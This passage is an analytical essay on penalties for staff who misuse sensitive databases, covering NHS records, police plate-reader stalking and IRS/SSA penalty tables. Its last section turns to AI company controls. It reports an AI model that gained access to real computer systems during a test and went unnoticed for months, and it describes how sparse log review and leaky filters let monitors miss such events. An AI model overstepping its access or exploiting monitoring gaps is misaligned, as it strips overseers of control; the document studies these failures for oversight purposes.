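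Discipline was also slow, and the first results came almost three years after the attack. Much of the delay was due to late discovery, but the severity of the possible penalties added to it. Each doubtful case went from a manager to a review group, then to an outside investigator, and often on to a disciplinary panel. The trust has a quicker procedure for employees who admit what they did, but its policy rules this out whenever dismissal is possible. An employer that reserves dismissal for the worst cases can use a quicker procedure for the rest.

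Once the trust knew about the snooping, it began checking the victims' records every fortnight, and by July 2025 it had found no further unauthorised access. Staff knew by then that people were reading the logs, although their curiosity about the attack had probably faded too. The trust is now working on a system to monitor access and send alerts about suspicious behaviour, which would let it respond in days instead of years.

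The NHS as a whole has put more emphasis on severe penalties. It issued new guidance in July 2026, after Nottingham and a case in which about 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened a badly injured child's records without proper justification. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) reports that hospitals will refer staff who snoop to the police and the data protection regulator, and that offenders could lose their professional registration or go to prison. The guidance also asks hospitals to limit access to what each job requires.

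Threats like these could make honest staff more hesitant to share information, which was already a problem in 2020, six years before the NHS began warning its staff about prison. That year the National Data Guardian, the official who speaks for patients in England on the use of their data, surveyed health and care workers about sharing information for treatment. Many found the law so hard to follow that they lacked the confidence to share what they should, and the Guardian concluded that patients might be suffering as a result.

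## Police officers who search databases for private ends

Police officers, like hospital staff, can open sensitive records quickly and usually without anyone's approval. An officer who stops a car needs to know straight away if the driver is wanted. American officers can typically look up criminal histories and driver's licence records, which include home addresses. Many can also find out where a car has been, because roadside cameras photograph every passing number plate and store the time and place.

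Most known misuse has a personal motive, such as a break-up, a quarrel or curiosity. iNFOnews' *A look at police abuse of confidential databases nationwide* describes an officer who looked up the basketball player LeBron James, the actor Dwayne Johnson and the governor of Florida, and called the searches "just a lapse in judgment". Other people misuse databases for money. From the late 1990s until 2008, a Michigan State Police dispatcher searched a database for personal information and sold it to attorneys.

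### The Associated Press count

Nobody keeps a national record of how often police officers search databases for private ends. The Associated Press (2016) tried to compile one by requesting records from agencies in all 50 states and, according to EFF, a digital-rights group, from about three dozen of the largest cities.

The reporters found more than 325 cases from 2013 to 2015 in which an agency fired or suspended someone for misusing a database, or the person resigned. In more than 250 others, the agency reprimanded the person or sent them to counselling, as The Week's *Hundreds of police officers abused databases to stalk lovers, journalists, enemies* reports. Computerworld mentions another 90 cases in which the discipline, if any, was unclear.

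Leaving out the unclear cases, a little over half of the outcomes were in the more severe group. But that group combines dismissals with suspensions, which may have lasted only a few days. We also can't use the totals to judge which penalties worked, because they don't show whether people who were only reprimanded misused the databases again.

The true number of cases is certainly higher, because agencies kept inconsistent records and handed over incomplete ones, and a lot of misuse goes unnoticed. For example, Minnesota's Department of Public Safety disclosed only a handful of disciplinary cases for those three years, according to Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016). Yet the state had found 88 people misusing its driver records in fiscal year 2012 alone.

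### Minnesota's driver records

The figure of 88 comes from the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013). More than 11,000 law enforcement staff used the state's driver records website that year and looked at the records of more than 1.4 million people.

The auditor estimated that over half of these users had made questionable searches. They had looked up themselves or people with the same last name, or had searched disproportionately for one sex. These patterns don't prove misuse, because a Minnesota officer named Johnson will stop many unrelated people with that name, and an officer who investigates domestic violence may search mostly for men. The auditor's staff didn't determine which searches were work-related, according to minutes of a hearing at the Minnesota Legislature (2013).

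Still, if only one in ten of the users with questionable searches had misused the website, there would have been more than 550 offenders, over six times as many as the state had identified.

CBS News reported that the state suspended 28 of the 88, for anything from 15 days to indefinitely, and sent letters to 44. Local agencies dismissed two. These penalties look graduated, but officers could not have known them in advance. A later update to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* notes that the state agencies in charge of the data had no written policy on sanctions for police users and had done little monitoring. Some former employees could also still log in.

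People whose records officers had opened also brought claims against the institutions. By April 2013, Minnesota cities and counties faced dozens of claims over driver data, according to the Austin Daily Herald's *No Austin, Mower law enforcement accused of abusing license data* (2013). If a city settles such a claim with public money, the officer may lose nothing. Minnesota disclosed only a small number of cases to the Associated Press. The claims and the bad publicity may have reduced misuse, but it is equally possible that the state kept or shared poor records.

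In 2017 the legislature chose a single severe penalty for wilful misuse of driver data. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2022 Minnesota Statutes* (2022) shows that from October 2018 the state had to "immediately and permanently revoke" the offender's access. The rule covered every user, not just state employees, according to Minnesota Driver and Vehicle Services' *Reminder* (2019). An officer who deliberately looked up one neighbour would therefore lose access for life, as would one who had looked up hundreds of people. For a patrol officer, who needs driver records all the time, this could be almost as bad as dismissal.

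The legislature softened the rule in 2023. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), the state must still discipline wilful violators, but it can choose between corrective action, suspending their access and revoking it. It must explain its decision in writing within five days, and the person can appeal. The law allows graduated sanctions but doesn't require them, since it doesn't specify the penalty for a first or second offence. The state must still refer to a prosecutor anyone who wilfully gains unauthorised access.

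The statute doesn't give a reason for the change, but one new clause forbids the state to discipline someone who properly opened a record for an authorised transaction, or to resolve a problem that didn't lead to a transaction. A clerk at a licensing office might do the latter several times a day, whenever a customer arrives without the right papers. The legislature may have worried that the old rule was frightening or punishing honest staff, though this is a guess from the wording.

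Minnesota has tried both a single severe penalty and a flexible one for misuse of the same database, which is close to the comparison needed to evaluate graduated sanctions. To make that comparison, a researcher would need the number of wilful violations per user under each rule. They would also need to know how often officials treated a suspected wilful violation as carelessness, because a lifetime ban gives a sympathetic official a good reason to do so. The law requires an independent audit of the system every two years, with public results, which could supply some of these figures.

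### Tracking partners with number-plate cameras

License plate camera records are more dangerous when misused than driver records, because they show where someone goes. The largest American supplier, Flock Safety, has more than 120,000 cameras that record 20 billion plate scans a month. Officers don't need a warrant to search the scans, and can set an alert for when a camera detects a particular car.

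*How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published by the Philadelphia Inquirer, found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing license plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. By late September the Post's count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026).

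*Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists nearly 90 cases involving romantic partners or rivals. Its publisher, the Institute for Justice, is a law firm that is suing cities over the cameras. The table gives a selection of cases from these sources and from news reports. Many of the accusations have not yet reached trial.

| Place | Searches | How it came to light | Outcome |
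|---|---|---|---|
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 in 10 days | Audit | Dismissal |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 in two months | A victim checked a website that publishes search logs | Criminal charge; resignation |
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 from January to May 2026 | Automated audit tool, in August | Arrest the next day; unpaid suspension |
| Braselton, Georgia (police chief) | About 600 in 13 months | He told his ex-girlfriend | Arrest; died before trial |
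| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands over several years | A reporter's inquiry | Dismissal |
| Leechburg, Pennsylvania | Not given | He sent his wife a screenshot | Guilty plea to stalking and official oppression; about 11 months in jail |
| Revere, Massachusetts | Not given | His ex-girlfriend complained to the police | Temporary unpaid suspension |
| Fort Bend County, Texas | Dozens, starting in January 2022 | Not given | Two-day suspension |
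| Tooele County, Utah | One car, with 20 sightings viewed | Not given | 18-month suspension of police certification |

The Braselton chief's ex-girlfriend learned of his searches in July 2024, when he promised never to look again. He kept searching for about another year and stopped in August 2025, the month she asked a court for a restraining order. The judge denied her request, but the chief may have realised that other people now knew about the searches. If so, his case resembles the hospital trial, where an email stopped almost everyone.

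Some officers keep searching after the authorities get involved. The officer in Shively ran 241 of his searches while the woman had a protection order against him, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*. In Jerome County, Idaho, a prosecutor complained about the sheriff to the state's attorney general. In the weeks that followed, the sheriff looked up his wife's car several times a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, although he may not have known about the complaint. Both men still had access to the system. Suspending their access as soon as there was a credible complaint, as the FBI often does with its own staff, would have stopped these searches whether or not a penalty could deter the men.

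### Who noticed?

Most of the cases on the Institute for Justice's list surfaced because a victim went to the police, usually as part of a wider complaint about stalking. The victims often knew about the searches only because the officer had told them or had turned up where they were. An officer who quietly looks up a neighbour or an ex gives the victim no such clue, so cases that come from victims probably overstate how much of the misuse is stalking rather than curiosity.

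Reporters prompted at least five of the listed cases, sometimes by spotting odd patterns in public search logs. Audits found the misuse in at least ten of the cases, eight of which date from 2026.

Part of the reason is Audit Assistance, a feature Flock introduced in April 2026 that scans officers' searches for suspicious patterns and alerts a supervisor. For example, it flags an officer who looks up the same plate under several case numbers, according to Kantra (2026). The feature exposed three former deputies in Bibb County, Georgia, among others. Albany, also in Georgia, fired five officers after an alert, and Putman (2026) reports that they also face criminal charges.

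Georgia has about 3% of the country's population but 21 of the nearly 90 listed cases, even though it is one of at least eight states that have made misuse of plate readers a crime. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes recent audits by Georgia agencies. More auditing produces more cases even if officers are behaving better, so the high count doesn't show that the law has failed. The cases do suggest that the threat of prosecution wasn't enough to deter officers who, until this year, had little reason to think that anyone was checking.

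Flock's officials point out that offenders are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Even 100 cases would be one in 1,400 users, and the cases have accumulated over several years. But the 88 people in Minnesota were about one in 125 users, in a single year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because newspapers mostly hear about serious cases, while Minnesota also counted those that ended with a letter. Still, the difference is so large that a lot of plate-reader misuse likely remains undiscovered. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, argues that even if Audit Assistance leads to more officers being caught, we can't tell what share of offenders it catches without knowing how many officers misuse the system.

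### Limits on searching

In August 2026, after a public backlash, Flock announced that it would make several optional safeguards compulsory by 1 January (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Every police customer will have to use Audit Assistance, which until then only a quarter to a third of agencies had switched on. If it detects abnormal searches, it will lock the user out until someone at the agency has reviewed them. Officers will have to enter a code that ties each search to a case, and the system will flag emergency overrides for review. Flock is also cutting the standard time it keeps camera data from 30 days to seven.

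The case code should make a difference, because a supervisor can check a case number much more easily than a word like "drugs". Agencies have been able to require a code since July 2025, but many let officers type whatever they liked. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners found that 85% of searches had a one-word justification such as "suspicious" and under 3% had a link to a criminal case. The officer in Shively wrote that he was investigating drugs, although the woman was not a suspect in any such case.

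An officer can still lie. The detective in Tooele County entered the number of a closed case, according to an investigation by KSL. He searched for only one car, so a tool that looks for repetition might well have missed him.

The shorter storage period works differently, by reducing what a snooper can gain. A single search will reveal a week of someone's movements instead of a month. The shorter period will do less to stop officers who search every day, because they can build up a history themselves.

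Security Management's *Clocking Flock* notes that these measures also depend on police agencies carrying them out. If the supervisor who gets the alert unlocks the account without asking questions, the officer loses a few hours of access at most. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" and wants officers to get a warrant before they search. Critics of the FBI want the same for its searches of Section 702 data. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, warned that strict rules could "chill the use of them altogether" and that waiting for a warrant could delay the response to an urgent threat.

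Some departments have gone further than Flock. Milwaukee took access away from most of its officers. Lufkin, Texas, switched off all its cameras after an officer allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. The shutdown prevents officers from misusing the cameras, but also from using them for legitimate work such as finding a missing child.

An alert or an accusation isn't proof of misuse. In August 2026 an investigation cleared an officer in Surprise, Arizona, of misusing license plate readers, according to ABC15's *Surprise officer cleared of misusing license plate readers* (2026). An agency can impose a temporary lockout before it knows all the facts, and a lockout does much less damage to an innocent officer than an automatic dismissal would.

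### Uneven penalties

Penalties for similar conduct vary widely. Fayetteville, Georgia, dismissed three officers who had allegedly looked up their own number plates or those of people they knew (Abusaid and Rolfes, 2026, *3 more Georgia police officers fired over alleged Flock camera misuse*). Fort Bend County suspended a lieutenant for two days for monitoring several people dozens of times. San Jose, California, fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser, but the officer faced no criminal charge. In Indiana, a sheriff's deputy faces more than 400 felony charges over searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and others.

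Much of this comes from how the United States organises its police. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies, most of which set their own rules, and no federal law on plate readers. In Idaho, the attorney general couldn't prosecute the Jerome County sheriff because misusing a plate reader isn't in itself a crime there. The sheriff resigned, and his successor, Gary Taylor, asked "what's to deter other people from doing the same thing?"

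Publicity also distorts perceptions of how officers are punished. The Institute for Justice found that nearly all of the officers on its list lost their jobs and faced criminal charges, whereas the Associated Press found hundreds of reprimands and similar penalties when it asked agencies for their records. Because reprimands, unlike arrests, usually don't make the news, officers who follow the news may overestimate the usual penalty, which could help deterrence. Officers who know how their own department has disciplined colleagues will have a more accurate idea.

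A single agency could at least penalize its own employees consistently, and some tax agencies try to do this with fixed tables of penalties. This would be harder in a police department when the offender is the chief, as in Braselton and in Creve Coeur, Illinois, because nobody in the department ranks above the chief to enforce the penalties. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation had to arrest the Braselton chief, whose ex-girlfriend had not felt safe asking his officers for help.

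A state can penalize an officer from outside the department by suspending their certification. Officers generally need certification to work anywhere in the state, so a suspension can still hurt someone who has resigned, much as losing a security clearance can. A state council imposed the Utah detective's 18-month suspension, and he has since left law enforcement. AI companies have no such licensing body to turn to.

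### Colleagues who keep quiet

Few cases seem to start with a report from a fellow officer, even though officers are well placed to notice misuse by colleagues. No case on the Institute for Justice's list is described as starting with a report from a colleague who wasn't also a target, although many of the descriptions omit how the case began.

Officers may not report colleagues who misuse databases partly because they do it themselves. An officer in Niceville, Florida, whose department fired him over 192 improper searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. His police chief replied that an audit had found only one person breaking the rules. Each man had an obvious interest in his own account. But if the officer was even partly right, many colleagues who might have reported him would have risked drawing attention to their own searches.

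Rank and loyalty can have the same effect. In Creve Coeur, the chief allegedly told other officers to track his ex-wife, and the deputy chief resigned over allegations that he had stalked her too. An officer who objected would have had to go outside the department. The wife of the officer in Leechburg warned the police department and the district attorney's office about him. She said many people knew what was going on but "just brushed me off". In Indianapolis, where prosecutors charged five officers in September 2026, one had allegedly used another officer's login to search for his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. It isn't clear whether the other officer knew.

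Severe penalties could make officers even less willing to report each other. An officer might report a friend for looking up an ex if the friend would only get a warning and lose access for a few weeks, but not if the friend would lose his job and face felony charges. This is a reason to start with a mild penalty, although none of these cases tests it, and some officers might not bother to report anything that leads only to a warning.

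Automated audits don't rely on people to report their friends, but somebody still has to act on the alerts. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective over his use of Flock to follow someone. He had been investigating another officer for misusing the same system.

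## Tax and benefit agencies with fixed penalties

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, and the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, tell their staff in writing what penalty to expect for snooping. They hold records on almost everyone in the country, and tens of thousands of their staff need to open those records to do their jobs. Managers at both agencies have kept more discretion than the written rules suggest, and outside arbitrators have sometimes reduced the penalties, even though written penalties ought to prevent the inconsistency common among police departments.

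### Making it a crime to look

IRS employees may open a tax record only when their assigned work requires it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes these rules in *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022). Employees may not look up their spouses, ex-spouses, close relatives or close friends, or celebrities whose records they don't need for their work. The IRS uses the term UNAX for wilful unauthorised access, including failed attempts. An employee who mistypes a taxpayer's number and opens the wrong file has not committed UNAX.

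Before 1997 the tax code penalised employees for disclosing tax information but not for reading it, according to the bill summary in ProPublica's *S.522*. The *Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act* (1997) made it a crime to inspect a tax record wilfully and without authority. The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, plus the costs of prosecution. A federal employee convicted under the act must also lose their job. Disclosure is still punishable by up to five years in prison.

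The act also let taxpayers sue over unauthorised inspection, and it required the government to notify them once prosecutors had charged someone. That duty alone would have produced few notices, because the Justice Department accepted only 35 of 2,043 referrals for prosecution from fiscal year 2012 to 2021. Of those 35, 24 ended in a finding of guilt. But the IRS must now also notify taxpayers whenever it proposes to discipline the employee. In fiscal year 2021 it notified 51 taxpayers about 11 violations.

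Each notice explains the taxpayer's rights, and the government may have to pay $1,000 for each unauthorised access. Disciplining an employee can therefore expose the institution to liability, which might make managers reluctant to act. Arlen and Kraakman warned about this kind of side effect, but GAO doesn't report any sign of it.

### Dismissal on paper, suspension in practice

Under the IRS penalty guide, managers should generally propose dismissal for any UNAX (unauthorized access to taxpayer records) violation, even a first one. The main exception is for employees who open their own records or those of a relative or someone else close to them. Their penalty ranges from a 14-day suspension to dismissal. A manager two or three levels above the employee usually makes the final decision, after weighing the seriousness of the offence, the chance that the employee will reform, and the penalties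 others have received.

The IRS closed 1,694 UNAX cases in the ten years that GAO reviewed. It substantiated 462 of them (27%) and found no proof of a violation in 852. It closed the other 380 without a decision because the employees had already left.

| Outcome of substantiated cases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 243 | 52.6% |
| Removal | 105 | 22.7% |
| Resignation | 35 | 7.6% |
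| Other, such as a reprimand, counselling or a caution letter | 79 | 17.1% |

Suspensions were more than twice as common as removals, even though removal is the standard proposal. This doesn't prove that managers ignored the guide. Many of the suspended employees may have looked up themselves or their families, and the figures don't separate them from the rest. The "other" group also includes some people who lost their jobs while on probation or in temporary posts. But a reprimand or a caution letter is milder than anything the guide recommends for UNAX, so at least some managers must have thought the recommended penalties too harsh for the case in front of them. (IRS officials also said that some cases turned out not to be UNAX at all.)

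The 380 people who left before a decision outnumbered everyone the IRS suspended or removed. If the IRS had substantiated their cases at the same 35% rate as the cases it finished, about 134 of them would have been violators. As at the NSA, leaving early let people avoid formal discipline, and they had plenty of time to do so because cases took 464 days on average. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, an independent watchdog, investigated first and took about 254 days, and the IRS then took another 211.

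The IRS aims to finish its part in 180 days but has averaged 332 since 2017. Officials blamed the delays on staffing, because the agency had closed its specialised UNAX unit a few years earlier and most of the experts had since retired. Appeals also caused delays, and cases that employees were known to have appealed took the IRS 409 days, about twice as long as the others.

### Social Security's four categories

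The SSA introduced its own table of penalties in June 1998 so that managers would treat violations consistently. It applies to anyone at the agency with access to personal data, and all employees must sign a statement each year that they have read and understood them. *The Social Security Administration's Monitoring of Potential Employee Systems Security Violations* (2004), an audit by the agency's Inspector General, lists the minimum recommended penalties for a first offence.

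| Category | Conduct | First offence |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unauthorised access without disclosure | 2-day suspension |
| IIA | Disclosure to someone entitled to the information | 2-day suspension |
| IIB | Disclosure to someone not entitled to it | 14-day suspension |
| III | Access for personal gain or with malicious intent | Removal |

These penalties rise with how serious the offence is. The audit doesn't list penalties for later offences, but the SSA's contract with its main union describes a common pattern for misconduct in general: a reprimand, a short suspension, a long suspension and then removal. Managers may skip steps for severe misconduct. The table omits the reprimand for every kind of unauthorised access.

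The audit describes one employee whose penalty did escalate, though only after a delay. The SSA first suspended the employee for three days for a Category I violation. A friend of the employee later complained to managers twice, suspecting that the employee had looked up the friend's personal information. The managers did nothing until the police arrested the employee over a domestic dispute with the friend. They then investigated, and the SSA suspended the employee for 15 days.

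### Were the penalties even?

The Inspector General's staff reviewed 308 cases from five regions between September 2000 and August 2003. They found that some employees had snooped for years and still received the minimum penalty for a first offence. One employee who looked up relatives over four years was suspended for two days. Another, who ran 50 improper searches over more than three years and passed information to a co-worker who was committing credit card fraud, was suspended for 14 days.

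The table contributed to this because its categories depend on disclosure and motive, not on how often someone searched. Managers could have gone above the minimum, but a published minimum can easily become the usual penalty. The penalty also depends on whether "first offence" means the first search or the first time the agency catches someone. The SSA treated four years of searches as one offence, so its most persistent snoopers got the same penalty as someone who had looked once.

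Penalties for repeat offenders were also hard to apply. The SSA had no central record of violations, so a manager couldn't be sure whether an employee who transferred from another region had a previous violation. In 63 of the 308 cases, the agency couldn't supply the personnel form that should have recorded the penalty, sometimes because it had sent a former employee's file to an archive.

Managers had more discretion than the table might suggest, because they chose the category for each violation. The auditors later recalled "numerous instances" in which managers had put violations from the two most serious categories into the milder ones. The auditors didn't explain why, but a manager who thinks a 14-day penalty is too harsh can reduce it to two days by choosing a milder category.

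Three years later the SSA was applying its table more carefully. In *Follow-up on the Social Security Administration's Monitoring of Potential Employee Systems Security* (2007), the auditors reviewed 108 cases from fiscal year 2006 and found none that had been placed in too mild a category. There were 73 cases in Category I, 20 in IIA, 12 in IIB and three in III. The cases in Categories I and IIA, 86% of the total, called for a minimum of just two days.

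The SSA had imposed about 85% of these penalties within a year of the violation, while the IRS averaged 464 days for the investigation and decision alone. A short suspension is presumably easier to settle than a dismissal. The comparison is rough because the IRS figures come from later years and include cases that ended without a penalty.

Some misconduct didn't fit the table. One SSA employee installed password-cracking software on a work computer. Managers told the employee to remove it and took no disciplinary action. The SSA Office of the Inspector General wanted the agency to apply its table to cases like this, but the SSA preferred ordinary progressive discipline, which it said could be just as severe. An AI company that wrote a table for unauthorised queries might also find that it lists no penalty for an employee who builds a tool to get around the logs.

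### When employees appeal

A published penalty should be easier to defend on appeal, because the employee knew about it and others have presumably received the same one. This has been only partly true at the SSA. The union contract requires "just cause" for all discipline. Union members can take a suspension to an arbitrator, and either side can then ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) to overturn the arbitrator's decision.

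In *Social Security Administration, St. Paul, Minnesota and American Federation of Government Employees* (2005), an employee had twice opened the records of her sister's ex-husband while handling child-support matters. The arbitrator thought she had meant to help and reduced her two-day suspension to a reprimand. The FLRA restored the suspension. It reasoned that the contract let managers skip milder penalties for severe behaviour, and that the arbitrator himself had called her actions serious.

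The FLRA overruled that decision five years later in *Social Security Administration and American Federation of Government Employees, Local 3239* (2010). An employee's father had found a Social Security number and asked her if it belonged to a dead relative. She looked it up and told him it was her brother's. She had worked at the agency for more than 25 years without being disciplined, but the SSA suspended her for 14 days, the minimum for Category IIB. An arbitrator cut this to two days, and the FLRA let the reduction stand because it held that a fixed minimum does not remove the need for just cause.

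The arbitrator's decision seems humane, and it shows how badly a fixed minimum can fit an unusual case. But it weakened the table as a guarantee of equal treatment, since a sympathetic arbitrator could now go below the minimum. One reduction can also lead to others. In *Social Security Administration, Seattle Region and AFGE, Local 3937* (2003), the arbitrator presumed that six other employees had already had two-day suspensions reduced, which bore on whether the penalty was consistent. The FLRA let the reduction of the grievant's suspension to one day stand.

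In the 2010 case, the arbitrator noted no evidence that the SSA had given anyone else a two-week suspension for improper access and disclosure. A complete record of past penalties might have helped the agency, if it had been following its own penalty table.

An SSA employee twice looked up a former co-worker's sister and told the co-worker what she found. The agency classed this as disclosure to someone entitled to the information and suspended the employee for two days. The arbitrator found that the co-worker was not entitled to it, so the minimum should have been 14 days, but cancelled the suspension altogether because the agency had not followed its own rules. The FLRA set aside the arbitrator's award in *Social Security Administration Office of Labor Management Relations and American Federation* (2004).

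Employees can appeal removals to a different body, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which considers, among other factors, whether a penalty is consistent with the agency's table. In *Dale R. Boring v. Social Security Administration* (2024), the Board gave a good deal of weight to earlier warnings. Boring, an investigator in the SSA Inspector General's office, had received a two-day suspension in 2013 for disclosing records to unauthorised people. In 2018 he ran 352 searches for outside agencies without the written requests the rules required. The SSA removed him in 2021.

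A judge reduced the removal to a 14-day suspension, mainly because she thought the agency had proved only three of its 303 specific allegations. The Board found that Boring had admitted to all of them and restored the removal in April 2024. It treated the 2013 suspension as a warning and noted that he had acknowledged the rules every year. The advance notice that a published scale gives employees therefore helped the agency defend its harshest penalty, though the final decision came more than five years after the searches.

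The case is also a rare example of someone who offended again after a mild first penalty. Boring believed that he was helping other investigators catch dangerous criminals and that he couldn't do his job within the rules. Someone with that conviction may be harder to deter than a clerk who looks up an ex-partner or is just curious. Several of his colleagues testified that the office had not enforced its rules before September 2018, so he may have had little reason to expect a second penalty. Under the 1998 table, a first disclosure to people not entitled to the information would normally have brought 14 days, not the two he received.

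### Did snooping become less common?

There is no good evidence that either agency's written penalties reduced snooping. The SSA's 308 cases over three years average about 103 a year, compared with 99 in the same five regions in fiscal year 2006. Both figures come from after the table took effect, so they can't show whether violations fell when the SSA introduced it, but they suggest that violations didn't decline much as staff got used to it. But the figures count penalties rather than offences, so better detection could have hidden a fall in snooping.

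More recent figures for the tax service have risen slightly. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Treasury Inspector General counted 115 cases of unauthorised access in 2020, 121 in 2021, 123 in 2022 and 125 in 2023 by July. As with the police cases in Georgia, closer monitoring could explain the increase, and so could a larger workforce. Administrative changes can also distort the figures. The IRS closed its fewest UNAX cases in fiscal year 2020, which officials attributed to a pause in discipline during the pandemic.

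The IRS never expected to rely on penalties alone. It thought the best long-term way to prevent and detect browsing was to modernise its computer systems so that it could restrict which records each employee could open, according to GAO's *Confidentiality of Tax Data* (1999). GAO later found that, as of December 2022, the IRS had left seven tax-processing systems off its inventory of systems that hold taxpayer information, which limited its ability to monitor efforts to prevent unauthorised access.

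## What AI companies and laws now require for internal access

AI companies have published a good deal about how they restrict and monitor access to their models, but much less about what happens to employees who misuse that access. By contrast, Social Security staff can read in advance that looking up a record without a reason will normally bring a two-day suspension. The new AI laws impose duties on companies and mostly leave employee discipline to them.

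Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, whose two 2026 risk reports describe its internal controls and several failures of those controls. In August The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Anthropic's controls may therefore look worse than those of companies that have disclosed less.

### Access to weights and to models without safeguards

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve any employee's request for access to model weights. Anthropic said in February that staff can reach the systems that hold weights only from devices the company has authorised. By July, Anthropic (2026) was listing two-party controls and separate checks on each user among the protections for its models during testing.

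Anthropic's security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines by their permissions rather than their skill. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, quotes an earlier edition of the company's safety policy, which promised robust controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning the risk from all other insiders. The standard therefore covers staff who aren't permitted to access the weights and leaves out the few who are. Requiring a second approver makes theft harder for those few, but Anthropic doesn't claim it can stop them, so more depends on vetting and on the consequences they expect to face.

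RAND's 2024 proposal for securing model weights grades security on five levels, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable governments. A company at the third level should be able to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly the fourth level for the whole industry once AI can replace a leading company's researchers or dramatically speed up their work.

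At that point, Anthropic argues, even a malicious employee with maximum access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would probably need an internal usage policy, with controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The cases of police chiefs who tracked their ex-partners support including the person at the top. But this is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

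Anthropic mostly explains what its models without safeguards are for, and says less about who may use them. In some cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic, the company removed the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse but kept the models' safety training. A helpful-only model lacks that training too. Removing the monitoring along with the filters is unfortunate, because it gives testers a more dangerous tool and less supervision.

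Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors its internal cybersecurity tests in real time, blocks a model that tries to break out, and alerts a person. The classifier does not screen for testers with private motives. The company has also asked outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor every run and stop any that exceeds its declared scope.

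Anthropic may not keep a record of what those outside testers do, because eligible external evaluations use a "zero data retention" setting that prevents it from storing the content. This could protect confidential test questions, but any log of a tester's requests would then have to come from the tester's own employer, which would also have to handle any discipline.

Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model that refuses fewer national-security requests, relies on yet another employer to police misuse. Its users must hold at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic reported in February that it did not monitor what they did. The threat of losing a clearance might deter some of them, as at the NSA.

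### Does logging deter if nobody reads the logs?

Just Security recommends logging partly because an internal model can generate sensitive information that no stored file contains, but the article gives no evidence for its claim that "logging deters misuse." In the hospital trial, logging did little to stop repeat violations unless staff also got an email about the first one, so deterrence seems to depend on whether anyone responds to the log.

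Anthropic staff read few of the transcripts that the company's main internal monitor flags. In February this monitor, itself an AI model, covered more than 90% of employees and checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands made by the company's coding assistant. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other software removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August staff were reading about 50 a week, according to extracts from Anthropic's second risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026).

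If the researcher picked 20 of the 10,000 flagged transcripts at random, each would have a one in 500 chance of being read. Suppose that every flag marked an employee's misuse and that managers dismissed everyone the researcher caught. If dismissal would cost an engineer $500,000, as in the earlier example, the expected cost of being flagged would be only $1,000. The real chance of being caught should be higher, because the software is meant to pass on the most worrying cases and the researcher also sees summaries of others.

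But this monitor looks mainly for models that deceive their users, sabotage a task or weaken the company's security, and isn't designed to catch staff. If an engineer asks for help with a private grudge and the model complies, the monitor may not flag it, because the model did what its user wanted. The company's security team runs separate systems meant to catch malicious insiders and outside attackers. Other filters screen much, but not all, of the internal traffic for misuse such as work on biological weapons. Anthropic described both in February but gave no figures for how often a person follows up an alert.

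Reading more of the flags would be tedious because most would be false. Suppose staff send a million requests a week and 100 of them are misuse. A monitor that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests would raise about 10,000 flags, of which 90 would be actual misuse. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in more than 99 of every 100 flags will probably start to skim.

Anthropic's coding assistant asks employees to approve certain commands, but the company found that even a simple attempt to make a malicious command look relevant could get it past them. The company thought this was probably because almost none of the commands they saw were malicious. Filtering software can make review less tedious but also somewhat less accurate. According to thezvi, the August version of one filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the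 genuine alarms.

Serious incidents can go unnoticed for months when no one reads the logs. In April 2026, an Anthropic model gained access to real computer systems during a test. Anthropic discovered this roughly three months later, when it began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Another incident, from January, came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. These incidents involved models, but a tester who misused the same systems might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

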